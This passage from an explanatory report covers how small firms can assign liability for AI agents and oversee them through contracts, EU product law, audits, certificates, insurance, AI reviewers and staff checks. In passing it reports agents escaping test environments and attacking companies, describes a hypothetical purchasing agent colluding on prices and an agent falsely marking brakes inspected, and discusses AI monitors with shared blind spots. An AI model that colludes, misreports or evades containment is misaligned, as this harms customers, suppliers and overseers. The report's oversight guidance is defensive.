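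Even if the applicants win, their case against Workday will do little to help the merchant with the useless trusses. The applicants rely on employment statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, whereas the merchant would be suing over its own commercial loss. A ruling against Workday also would not release the employers that used its tools from liability.

The rulings so far suggest which records a firm should keep. The group covers only people whose applications went through AI features that an employer had turned on, and Lin treats screening on criteria the employer chose as the employer's own act. Strydom concludes that an employer should be able to show which features it turned on, what criteria it set and why. The employer cannot assume that the vendor's tests will help, because the court allowed Workday to keep its bias testing confidential as part of its lawyers' advice. A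 dental practice that uses an agent to sort applications for a receptionist's job would need the same records.

### What European product law offers

The European Union will soon give some injured people a more direct claim against software makers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on defective products, which cover software, according to the Council of the European Union's text. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

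Suppose a van hire firm in Rotterdam uses an agent to keep its maintenance records. The agent marks a van's brakes as inspected when nobody has looked at them, and a customer crashes and breaks a leg. The customer can claim compensation from the software's manufacturer by showing that the software was defective and caused the injury, without showing that anyone was careless. If the software is too complex for the customer to prove the defect, a court can in some circumstances presume it. A liability cap in the manufacturer's contract with the hire firm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the customer.

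The hire firm can recover almost nothing for its own losses under the directive, which covers only damage suffered by natural persons, not companies. The owner would do little better as a sole trader. The draft in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* excluded property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the final directive keeps that exclusion, so the wrecked van is not covered. Cancelled bookings are not covered either, because they are neither an injury nor damage to property. The firm has to rely on its contract with the vendor for those losses.

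### Purchasing agents that agree prices with rivals

An agent can also expose a firm to claims by pursuing its assigned goal too aggressively. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that is told to find the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. The agreement could draw the attention of competition authorities to the firm and start a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented it.

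Suppose a sawmill has been charging $4.50 a board, and the agents of three local merchants agree by message to pay no more than $3.80. The building-supplies merchant, who buys 10,000 boards a month, saves $7,000 a month and might see only good news. The order, delivery note and invoice all agree, the money goes to the right account, and the bookkeeper has no reason to question a low price.

American competition law bars rival buyers, as well as rival sellers, from agreeing on prices, and a supplier that wins such a case can recover three times its loss. After a year, the sawmill would have lost $84,000 on this merchant's orders alone and could claim $252,000. A vendor whose liability is capped at $6,000 would pay very little of that.

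The law is less clear about an agreement that no human knew about. The rules on electronic agents suggest that a court could attribute the agents' messages to the firms, but those rules cover contracts, not competition. If the three agents arrived at the same maximum without communicating, perhaps because they ran on the same model, the sawmill would have a harder case, since similar prices alone do not usually prove an agreement.

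The owner can reduce this risk without understanding the model. The owner can set a delegation boundary that allows the agent to negotiate with sellers but forbids it to discuss prices with other buyers. Anyone who reads a sample of the agent's messages would recognise a proposal from a competitor.

### Who ought to pay

A common principle in the economics of law is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because this gives that party a reason to prevent it. For many faults in an agent, that party is the vendor, because one fix protects all its customers.

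Suppose a fault in how an agent detects duplicate bills costs 3,000 customers an average of $40 a year each, and the vendor could fix it for $30,000. No customer will sue over $40. But if the vendor had to refund the duplicates, it would pay $120,000 a year and would gain by fixing the fault at once.

A vendor can also spread a large loss that would ruin one customer. If one customer in a hundred loses $60,000 each year, the vendor could cover every such loss by charging each customer another $600, a tenth of the merchant's present fee. (Insurance can spread losses in a similar way.)

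However, the firm chooses the agent's tasks and grants its permissions, and the vendor cannot know that a particular customer has let its agent order made-to-measure trusses. A guaranteed refund may also make the firm careless, since complacent overseers would have even less reason to check the agent's work.

Suppose the merchant can have someone compare every special order with the builder's drawings for $1,500 a year in staff time. This lowers the yearly chance of a $60,000 loss from 5% to 1%, and the expected loss from $3,000 to $600. The check is worth doing because it costs less than the $2,400 it saves. If the vendor covers every loss, the merchant saves nothing by checking and may stop. The vendor would then have to charge each customer $3,000 instead of $600 to cover the losses, so careful firms would be paying for careless ones.

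Sharing the loss is an obvious compromise, but how well it works depends on the terms. The table compares four arrangements using the same figures, on the assumptions that the whole $60,000 is recoverable and that the merchant checks only if checking saves it more than $1,500.

| Who pays for a $60,000 loss | What checking saves the merchant each year | Does the merchant check? | Vendor's expected cost per customer each year |
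|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor pays $6,000 and the merchant $54,000 | $2,160 | Yes | $60 |
| Each pays half | $1,200 | No | $1,500 |
| The merchant pays the first $5,000 and the vendor the rest | $200 | No | $2,750 |
| The vendor pays if the merchant checked; the merchant pays if it did not | $3,000 | Yes | $600 |

The usual cap keeps the merchant careful, but the vendor can gain only $60 a year per customer by preventing these errors. Under an even split, the merchant would bear the full cost of checking and receive only half the benefit. Making payment depend on whether the merchant checked works best here, because it gives the merchant a reason to check and the vendor a reason to reduce the errors that a careful customer would miss.

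These figures are invented, and a real firm would not know its chances so precisely. The last arrangement also relies on the firm's records to prove that the check took place. Most importantly, people must be able to do the check. Participants in Yan's experiment often approved overreaching actions even when they saw every request. A contract that treats a click on "Approve" as proof of supervision, and then shifts the whole loss to the firm, would demand more attention than people have shown they can give. A fairer contract would require a specific task, such as comparing the span on the order with the span on the drawing.

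American law already uses a version of this for errors in messages between a buyer and a seller. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the two can agree on a procedure for catching errors. If one party skips the procedure and would have caught the error by following it, the party that did follow it can escape the effects of the faulty message. The reason, according to the official comments, is that the party that skipped the procedure was best placed to avoid the problem. A firm and its vendor could write a similar rule into their contract.

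Payment companies could absorb some losses too. Banks generally treat a purchase by an agent as the responsibility of the customer who authorised it. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, American Express is the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The article is for consumers, so a firm would need to check whether its business card has the same protection. The rules for bank transfers may also change. In *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), the Uniform Law Commission announced a joint review of how American commercial law divides losses from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers, which could eventually affect cases like the $4,800 payment.

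The best contract for a small firm would probably divide losses according to which safeguard failed. The vendor would cover losses, even those well above a year's fees, if its software failed to enforce a limit on the agent, or if the vendor changed the model without notice and the new one caused the error. The firm would pay for mistakes within the permissions it had granted, unless it had done the checks the contract required and the error got through anyway. A merchant paying $500 a month probably lacks the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can still require a person to compare each made-to-measure order with the drawing and approve it before the sawmill cuts the wood.

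## Can the vendor, an outside expert or another AI watch the agent instead?

Checking every made-to-measure order against a drawing takes time and attention, and people miss errors even when they are looking. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, the firms that deploy agents and the people who use them should share the work of oversight, but that it now falls almost entirely on users. A non-technical firm could try to pass some of that work to an outsider or to more software. How much this helps depends on what the outsider or software can see and who pays for it.

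### What the vendor sees and what it reports

A vendor can notice rare faults because it handles so many transactions. Suppose a fault makes an agent pay one bill in 5,000 twice. The garden centre handles 1,440 bills a year, so it would meet the fault about once every three and a half years and might never suspect a pattern. A vendor with 3,000 customers of that size handles 360,000 bills a month, and its agents would pay 72 of them twice. If one affected customer in ten complained, the vendor would receive about seven similar complaints a month. The vendor also has engineers who can find the cause and fix it for all customers.

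But the vendor cannot easily tell which bills are wrong. Two £90 payments to a compost supplier could be a duplicate or could cover two deliveries. The vendor can count crashes, refused payments and entries that customers later correct, but if an error causes no crash or refused payment, the vendor won't see it until a customer finds it. Vendor monitoring therefore still depends partly on customers checking the agent's work.

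The vendor also has a reason not to tell customers about the duplicate payments. If the news led 2% of them to cancel, and each pays $500 a month, the vendor would lose $360,000 a year in revenue. It could avoid this by fixing the fault without telling anyone. The fix would stop future bills from being paid twice, but customers would not know to look for the ones that already had been.

Some AI companies do publish embarrassing failures. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies, with no reported damage. These disclosures are encouraging, but the victim of a cyberattack may discover it anyway, whereas a vendor could much more easily leave a duplicate payment for compost unmentioned.

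A firm can ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to report any fault that may have affected the firm's records and to list the transactions involved. It can also ask to see the last such report the vendor sent. If a vendor has thousands of customers and has never sent one, it probably does not report these faults.

### Accountants and IT providers

The firm pays its own accountant, so the accountant has less reason than the vendor to play down a fault. The accountant also knows what a ledger should look like, but may see the books only a few times a year and may know little about agents. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* explains that accountants who assess AI need people on their team who understand code, data security, and how to test and monitor a system in use. They also need access, which developers rarely grant.

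Accountancy firms have begun to sell this work. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes services from risk assessments to tests of whether a model meets performance criteria. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* advertises reports based on agreed-upon procedures, in which an accountant runs specified tests and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. However, Melissa Robertson said in CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* that many firms were still exploring such services. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, told the Journal of Accountancy that tests of how a system functions are more likely to take place at the developer, while work for firms that use AI may focus on governance. The garden centre might therefore pay for a review of its policies and learn little about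 how the agent behaves.

A small, specific request to its existing accountant would probably be more useful, as long as the sample is well chosen. If the agent gets 1% of bills wrong and the accountant checks 30 at random each quarter, the chance that the sample includes even one wrong bill is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

The accountant could instead check every change to a supplier's bank details and every first payment to a new supplier. These are few, and a mistake in one can cost the firm the most.

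An IT provider could confirm that the agent has its own login, that the bank refuses a payment of £501, and that someone can cut off the agent's access quickly. These are ordinary IT tasks, although the provider would need to learn how the agent connects to the accounts and the bank. The provider would not know whether the pots arrived. It is unclear whether local IT providers routinely offer to supervise agents. In the Journal of Accountancy article, an EY partner describes IT professionals working alongside the auditor, each supplying knowledge the other lacks. A provider that earns commission on the agent would judge it less independently.

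### What an auditor's report on the vendor covers

The vendor may offer the firm an independent auditor's report instead. In the United States, this is usually a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. A SOC 1 report covers a service provider's controls that affect its customers' financial records, so it is the most relevant to an agent that pays bills. A SOC 2 report covers controls over security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). A SOC 3 report is a version of SOC 2 for general readers.

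These reports assume that the customer carries out some of the controls, which auditors call complementary user entity controls. Crowe's *What Are CUECs in SOC Reports and Why Do They Matter?* explains that the report must disclose these controls but the provider does not have to carry them out. A study guide, Open Exam Prep's *22.3 Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, gives the example of a payroll company whose calculations may be accurate only if the customer approves changes to employee records and reviews the payroll before it is released. For an agent, the equivalents would be approving changes to the supplier list and reading the list of pending payments.

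According to Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls*, the contract does not always spell out these duties, and the reader of the report has to document how the firm meets each one. In another example, from the audit firm Linford & Co, the provider's contingency plan covers only the provider's operations, so customers need their own plan. A bookkeeper who files the report without reading it may not be doing the checks that its conclusions depend on.

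The report is also limited in time and scope. According to Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a report on January to June is no evidence about the following December. The provider's managers can write a letter to cover the gap, but the auditor has not tested the claims in it. The auditor may also leave out, or "carve out", the provider's own suppliers. If the vendor's report carves out the developer of the model that reads the invoices, it contains no tests of that company.

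SOC reports predate agents, and the AICPA has proposed updating the SOC 2 criteria. The additions include AI governance, model monitoring and prompt manipulation (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). If the AICPA approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Until then, a clean SOC 2 report may reveal little about how an agent responds to a forged email.

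### What the newer certificates test

In 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1, a certificate specifically for agents. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards and helps close them. It then tests the agent with attacks and awkward cases, including prompt injection and attempts to make it use tools without authority. Finally, an accredited auditor reviews the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, one of these auditors.

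The certificate is becoming established in accounting. Bramwell (2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*) reports that the AICPA has partnered with AIUC. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the result as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments. In November BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, said its platform was the first of its kind to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

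For a firm worried about forged emails, attack tests are more relevant than a review of passwords and backups. But the tests cover many other things too, some of which matter little when an agent is matching invoices. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, for example, lists quarterly tests for angry responses and offensive content. No general test can show whether the agent will notice that twenty of the garden centre's pots are missing.

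The security specialist Zeltser raises more serious doubts in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to submit. The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certificate holders. In bookkeeping, this would be a failure to segregate duties. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

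AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost AIUC money when certified agents caused losses. That is a real incentive if AIUC bears much of the loss itself. According to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026), Lloyd's, the London insurance market, provides the underwriting, so other insurers presumably carry at least part of the loss.

Zeltser still considers the certificate useful evidence, and recommends asking which agent, tools, model versions and data it covered, and what the latest quarterly retest found. The owner of a garden centre can email those questions to the vendor. If the vendor replies that the certificate covers "our AI platform", the owner still doesn't know whether it covers the agent that pays the bills.

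### Does an insurer inspect the agent or only price it?

Insurance pays after a loss, so it can replace oversight only if insurers check their customers' agents or make those agents safer. Before relying on insurance, the firm needs to know whether its policies still cover AI.

For years, ordinary business policies covered losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded it, but Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that this is changing. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition covers any system that is trained on data and can create text or other content, which would include most agents built on language models. If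 the building-supplies merchant's agent told a builder that a beam could carry a load and the beam collapsed, an insurer using this form could refuse to pay.

Two narrower forms exclude only part of this. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the three forms. Approval does not mean that every policy contains an exclusion, so the owner has to read the renewal papers. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies and that most clients have not checked. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risks,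 so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

General liability insurance would probably not have paid for the merchant's useless trusses in any case, since nobody was hurt and no one else's property was damaged. Most cyber policies require a security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data, but as Claims Journal explains, an agent can cause a loss while using access that the firm deliberately gave it. The trusses involved no intruder or stolen password, so a cyber policy might not have paid for them either. Because the $4,800 payment began with a forged email, a policy that covers payment fraud might cover it. The merchant should ask whether that cover still applies when software rather than an employee acted on the email.

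Cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some of them may still treat it as a non-cyber event. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specific cover for problems like false outputs or a model that performs worse than expected. A merchant with a large exposure could ask a broker about these policies, but should first check that "false output" includes a wrong order.

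AIUC was founded on the argument that insurers should also inspect. Its co-founder Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, carry out car crash tests, and that AI needs something similar. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* reports that AIUC requires firms to show documented controls before it insures them. Harbor, a newer start-up, has raised $10 million and plans to go further by monitoring all of a company's agents, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)).

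These companies are exceptions so far, and a small firm is unlikely to get an individual inspection. If the merchant's expected loss is $600 a year, an insurer charging perhaps $900 could not afford to send an engineer for a day. The insurer would have to rely on a questionnaire or on tests of the vendor's product, so the firm would again depend on certificates.

Insurers also have little claims history to work from. Unlike house fires, which mostly happen one at a time, a bad update could affect all of a vendor's customers in the same week. If each of 3,000 customers lost $60,000, the claims would total $180 million. Insurers that cover an agent's errors may therefore limit or exclude losses from such an event.

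### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI can look at every bill, which no accountant or insurer will do. PYMNTS describes "guardian agents" that monitor other agents and can flag, throttle or block their actions. Throttling slows the agent down, for instance by allowing only five payments an hour while someone investigates. At the merchant's office, the agent would send its proposed $4,800 payment to the guardian before sending it to the bank. The guardian would compare the payment with the firm's rules and earlier payments, detect the new account number, and hold the payment for the bookkeeper.

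A guardian that only flags payments may alert someone after the money has left. Blocking works if the agent has no other route to the bank. If the agent keeps its own bank login and the guardian just reads a copy of the log, the guardian can flag a payment but can't stop it.

A guardian built on a language model can look for problems that nobody has written a rule about, such as an invoice for bedding plants in November. It can also be wrong, as the AI chief executive in Project Vend often was. Suppose the agent makes an error on 1% of bills and the reviewer misses 20% of those errors. Then

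1% × 20% = 0.2%

of all bills are wrong and get through. This assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch one kind of error as another. If it has all the same blind spots as the agent, it approves every error and the whole 1% remains.

Recent experiments have found that AI reviewers miss well over 20% of errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had reportedly written. Models then reviewed the work in 900 sessions. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the work together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%.

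A different model helped, but it is unclear why. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so its advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. This matters because a vendor that pays for each review can save money by using a cheap model. Song's records for the same-model reviews are also incomplete, and none of the tasks involved bookkeeping.

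*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested AI systems on errors inserted into research papers. One system found 47.3% of altered mathematical symbols, barely more than the 45.8% found without its extra machinery. Another found only 10% of errors in reasoning. Some systems list only their five to ten most important comments, so they may have detected errors they didn't report. Developers have since released stronger models than those in either study, so current AI reviewers may well catch more.

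Better models do not necessarily make more independent reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap, and that the overlap is substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. According to Song's summary, when two models on a public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong ones would agree about a third of the time. Part of the overlap may be reasonable, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others.

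Buying the reviewer from another developer reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 models from five families judge the same claims. When the models were compared in pairs, both misjudged 13.3% of the false claims. Combining different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did not reduce the share of false claims that both models misjudged. The correlation was 0.25, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means the models always err together.

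The same figure shows what a second reviewer would add. If each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.25, both miss

0.2² + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%

of them, twice the 4% they would miss if their mistakes were unrelated. The table applies these rates to 10,000 bills, of which the agent has got 100 wrong.

| Reviewer | Share of errors missed | Wrong bills that get through |
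|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 |
| One that misses a fifth of errors | 20% | 20 |
| Two that each miss a fifth, with unrelated misses | 4% | 4 |
| Two that each miss a fifth, with a correlation of 0.25 | 8% | 8 |
| A pair as good as Song's mixed pair | 43.3% | 43 |
| One with all the agent's blind spots | 100% | 100 |

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of wrong bills but also flags 5% of correct ones. Of the garden centre's 1,440 bills a year, about 14 are wrong, and the reviewer flags 12 of them along with 71 correct bills. Six out of seven alerts are false, so the bookkeeper may stop reading them carefully. Yan's experiment showed that even a correct alert does not guarantee a refusal.

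The records a reviewing AI can see may matter as much as the model it runs on. If it has the supplier's old bank details and last month's statement, it can check a forged email against them. Before paying for a second AI, the firm should ask which model it runs on, what records it can see and whether it can stop a payment, and then test it on a few bills the firm knows are wrong.

### Which duties the firm can hand over

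Outsiders can do much of the technical work and some of the routine checking, but each arrangement leaves the firm with a related task.

| Duty | Who can take it on | What the firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix faults in the agent | The vendor | Report errors, and correct the records they affected |
| Test the agent against attacks | An independent assessor | Check that the tests covered the agent and model it uses |
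| Confirm that logins and limits work | An IT provider | Choose the limits |
| Examine past payments | An accountant | Keep the delivery notes and supplier contacts |
| Pay for a rare, large loss | An insurer | Read the exclusions and carry out the required checks |
| Screen every bill before payment | A second AI | Decide what to do about the bills it flags |

Two duties are harder to outsource. One is deciding what the agent may do, which depends on how much money the firm can afford to lose and which suppliers it must not upset. The other is supplying facts known only inside the business, such as how many pots arrived broken. An outside bookkeeper could do both after a few months working closely with the owner, but would by then be working much like a member of staff.

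The firm also remains responsible for the result, whether the vendor, an outside expert or another AI watches the agent. The Journal of Accountancy makes the same point about auditors' reports, which help a customer assess its risk but do not relieve it of responsibility.

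## What can the firm's own staff do to supervise an agent?

With a written routine and a few hours a week, staff can do most of the supervision that a firm cannot hand to outsiders. Take a wholesaler in Cork with fifteen employees that sells catering supplies to cafés and hotels. It receives 400 supplier bills a month, totalling about €300,000. The bookkeeper wants an agent to handle the bills, and the office manager can stand in for her.

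### From a written task to an agent that pays

The bookkeeper starts by describing the task on one page: where bills arrive, what she compares them with, which account each kind belongs to and what she does when something is wrong. Writing it down tends to bring out details that only she knew, such as a supplier whose credit notes always come a month late.

The page also names who is in charge. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It would rather they name a reviewer and specify what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom to contact next. At the wholesaler, the bookkeeper may suspend the agent without asking anyone. She must suspend it after any payment to a wrong account, and then phone the owner.

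Next, the agent works alongside the existing process, without permission to change anything. Bryan Sng, whose company sells an accounting agent, tells INTHEBLACK that firms should first test an agent "on work where you already know the right answer". The bookkeeper could use 200 of last year's bills, including every one that the firm disputed, paid twice or entered wrongly. She should test the agent on the awkward ones several times because, as Zhu and Cai point out, one completed run shows that a system can do a task but is little evidence of how reliably it will. Even five correct results in a row can mislead, since an agent that handles a certain kind of bill correctly only nine times in ten has a 59% chance of achieving them.

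For the following month, the bookkeeper enters new bills as usual while the agent puts its own entries in a separate list, and the office manager compares the two. The bookkeeper should not see the agent's entries before entering the bills, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already been given. Some of the differences will be the bookkeeper's mistakes, which are also useful to find because few small firms know their own error rate, and without it they can't tell whether the agent is better or worse.

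In the third stage, the agent drafts each entry and payment. The bookkeeper corrects any errors, records them, and decides whether to approve the draft. She and the owner should agree beforehand on a pass mark, such as 300 consecutive drafts with the right supplier, amount and bank account. If they set it after seeing the results, they may be tempted to excuse a bad draft.

The agent acts alone only after that, within limits that the bank enforces. It might begin by paying bills under €300 from the wholesaler's twenty most-used suppliers, while payments for all other bills remain drafts.

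The last stage is a monthly review for as long as the firm uses the agent. The owner and the bookkeeper go through the errors, near misses and missed checks, then decide whether to expand, maintain or reduce the agent's authority. Zhu and Cai propose expanding its authority only where there is evidence that the firm can trace the agent's work, limit its authority, detect its failures, recover from them and keep people in control. They offer this as a rule of thumb, not a score that a firm could calculate.

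The sequence as a whole is untested in small firms. It is based on how firms introduce accounting software and new employees, and Sng recommends reviewing an agent like a new hire on probation. But three months of good work predicts future performance less reliably for an agent than for a new hire, because an agent can change suddenly when its vendor updates the model.

### Checks that need only knowledge of the business

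Each morning the office manager uses her own login to download the previous day's payments from the bank, usually about twenty, and checks them against the ledger. A payment with no ledger entry could be a theft, or the agent may have failed to record it. If an entry is marked as paid but has no matching payment, the supplier is still waiting for the money. If the agent entered and paid a bill twice, both payments will match ledger entries, so once a week she also sorts the payments by supplier and looks for equal amounts.

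Collin Jin of Deloitte China recommends in INTHEBLACK that a junior employee check an agent's output and a senior one check it again. The bookkeeper can do the second check here, provided she looks at the bills themselves and not just at the office manager's ticks.

Phone calls to suppliers need more care than they used to. The Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* describes an email that the accountant Rumbi Petrozzello received in a chief executive's name, asking for a payment. The email included a long exchange between the chief executive and the finance chief below the request, with accurate details about the company. Fraudsters also invent suppliers, with websites, tax forms and phone lines on which software answers in a human voice. A bookkeeper who calls the number on a suspicious invoice may therefore talk to the fraudster's software without knowing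 it.

Besides calling a number already on file, she can ask about something only the real contact would know, such as the pallet she sent back last week. The guide also recommends keeping the supplier list as short as possible and looking for entries that share a bank account or list only a post office box as their address. If the wholesaler has 600 suppliers and buys from 90, it can archive the rest in an afternoon.

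The office manager can test whether the bookkeeper notices bad drafts by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Over a month, she alters ten of the agent's drafts, raising a price in some and adding goods that never arrived to others. The bookkeeper knows that this happens but not when. The office manager keeps a list of the altered drafts and, if the bookkeeper approves one, cancels it before the bank releases the money.

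Suppose the bookkeeper catches seven of the ten, and in the same month finds 14 genuine errors. If she catches 70% of genuine errors as well, there were about

14 ÷ 0.7 = 20

of them, and six got past her. The estimate is rough. Seven catches out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. It is still much better than asking her how confident she feels, given how little confidence told the researchers in *Looks Fine to Me*. She should also see the three she missed.

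Staff can test the agent by giving it a task that it cannot complete and seeing whether it reports the failure, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. For example, an office manager could ask it to match a bill to a delivery note that does not exist.

Staff also have to practise stopping the agent. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof that anyone is in control. Twice a year, on a day when the bookkeeper is out, the owner could announce that the agent is paying the wrong account and time the response. The office manager then removes the agent's login at the bank, cancels the payments it has scheduled and processes the day's bills by hand from the one-page description. If this takes two hours because only the bookkeeper has the administrator's password, the firm has found the problem before a real emergency. Before switching the agent back on, the office manager should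 look for bills it had entered but not yet paid, since the agent or a colleague could pay them twice.

Staff should also check the backups regularly. PocketOS had backups, but some were gone and the ones it could still reach were three months old. Once a quarter, the bookkeeper should restore the ledger to a separate place, find five entries from the previous day and compare the totals with the live version. If the firm makes a copy only once a week, it could lose the entries for about 90 bills. Some online accounting programs don't let customers restore anything themselves. With those, she can export the ledger and the list of unpaid bills and keep them where the agent's login can't reach them.

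### How many bills to check

Daily reconciliation will not reveal a wrong tax code or an inflated price, so the bookkeeper also has to compare some bills with the original documents. If a share *p* of the bills is wrong and she checks *n* of them at random, the chance that she sees at least one wrong bill is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of bills are wrong, checking 300 instead of 30 raises the chance of catching at least one error from 26% to about 95%. The chance is lower if the person checking fails to recognise some wrong bills, or if errors are rarer than 1%.

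| Bills checked | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong | The same, if she recognises only half of the wrong bills | Chance if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |

An error-free sample is weaker evidence than it seems. If *n* checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 clean checks, that limit is 1%, and at 1% the agent would get 48 of the year's 4,800 bills wrong. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean checks, or every bill for more than seven months. If she recognises only half of the wrong bills she sees, the limit after 300 clean checks doubles to 2%.

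This holds only if the sample is random. A spreadsheet can pick the bills, but the agent should not, nor should a bookkeeper, who would tend to pick the short ones.

Random samples are also bad at finding rare, large losses, because a €40 bill is as likely to be checked as a €24,000 one. If one €24,000 payment in the month goes to a false account, 30 random checks out of 400 have a 7.5% chance of including it. Auditors address this with monetary unit sampling, which selects euros instead of bills. The bookkeeper lists the month's bills with a running total and picks a random number between 1 and 10,000. She checks the bill that contains that euro of the total, then the bill that contains every 10,000th euro after it. For €300,000 of bills this gives 30 selections, the same number as before. Every bill of €10,000 or more is certain to be checked, while a €500 bill has a 5% chance.

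Both methods start from what the agent entered, so neither can find bills it left out. To find those, the office manager has to take a few delivery notes and supplier emails and check that the matching bills are in the ledger. Changes of bank details are rare and mistakes in them are costly, so she should check every one rather than a sample.

At 30 checks a month, the bookkeeper needs ten months to reach 300, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. So she keeps a pack of 50 old bills with known answers, weighted towards the awkward ones. She runs the agent on it after every update, and also once a month because vendors don't always announce updates. This will usually show if the agent has become much worse. If a new fault affects one bill in 20, a random pack of 50 has a 92% chance of including an affected bill, but if it affects one in 100, the chance is only 39%. After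 a known update, the agent should therefore go back to drafting for a few weeks while she checks every bill.

### Keeping the overseer alert and in practice

All of these checks rely on a bookkeeper who pays attention and still knows how to do the job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears people down, and they list about two dozen measures against it. They ran no experiments of their own. They took most of the measures from research on other kinds of automation and mark two as new proposals.

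| Measure | What the wholesaler could do | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the agent's answer | The bookkeeper writes down what she expects to pay, then opens the draft | Experiments in which people made single decisions with AI advice, though users tend to dislike designs that curb their reliance on it |
| Planted errors | Ten altered drafts a month, with a break or a swap after several misses | Indirect: in *Looks Fine to Me*, people caught more silent errors after seeing how their first solutions had done |
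| Breaks and rotation | No approval session over 45 minutes, and the office manager takes over every other week | Research on fatigue and automation in other work |
| Practice without the agent | Twenty bills by hand each month | Research on loss of skill, which does not show how much practice is enough |
| Tracking how long reviews take and how often people refuse | Compare January's approvals with June's | Research on time pressure, and on doctors who receive repeated alerts |
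| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when more is at stake | Count how often she opens the delivery note for a large bill | New proposal, untested |

The other new proposal is to track whether an agent's writing becomes smoother or more confident as its reviewer tires. A firm of fifteen people can safely leave this tracking to researchers.

The measures that depend least on the bookkeeper's state of mind look the most promising for a small firm. Mitchell and colleagues note that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits still work when someone's judgement has slipped, whereas training people to notice their own tiredness only helps if they do notice it.

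They acknowledge that measuring the reviewer has its own dangers. Records of how long she takes over each bill are a form of surveillance, and the owner could later use them to judge her performance. If she knows that quick approvals look bad, she can leave a draft open without reading it. It would be more useful to stop judging her by the number of bills she clears. They also recommend that nobody approve output that benefits them, so a sales manager who wants more stock should not approve the agent's order for it.

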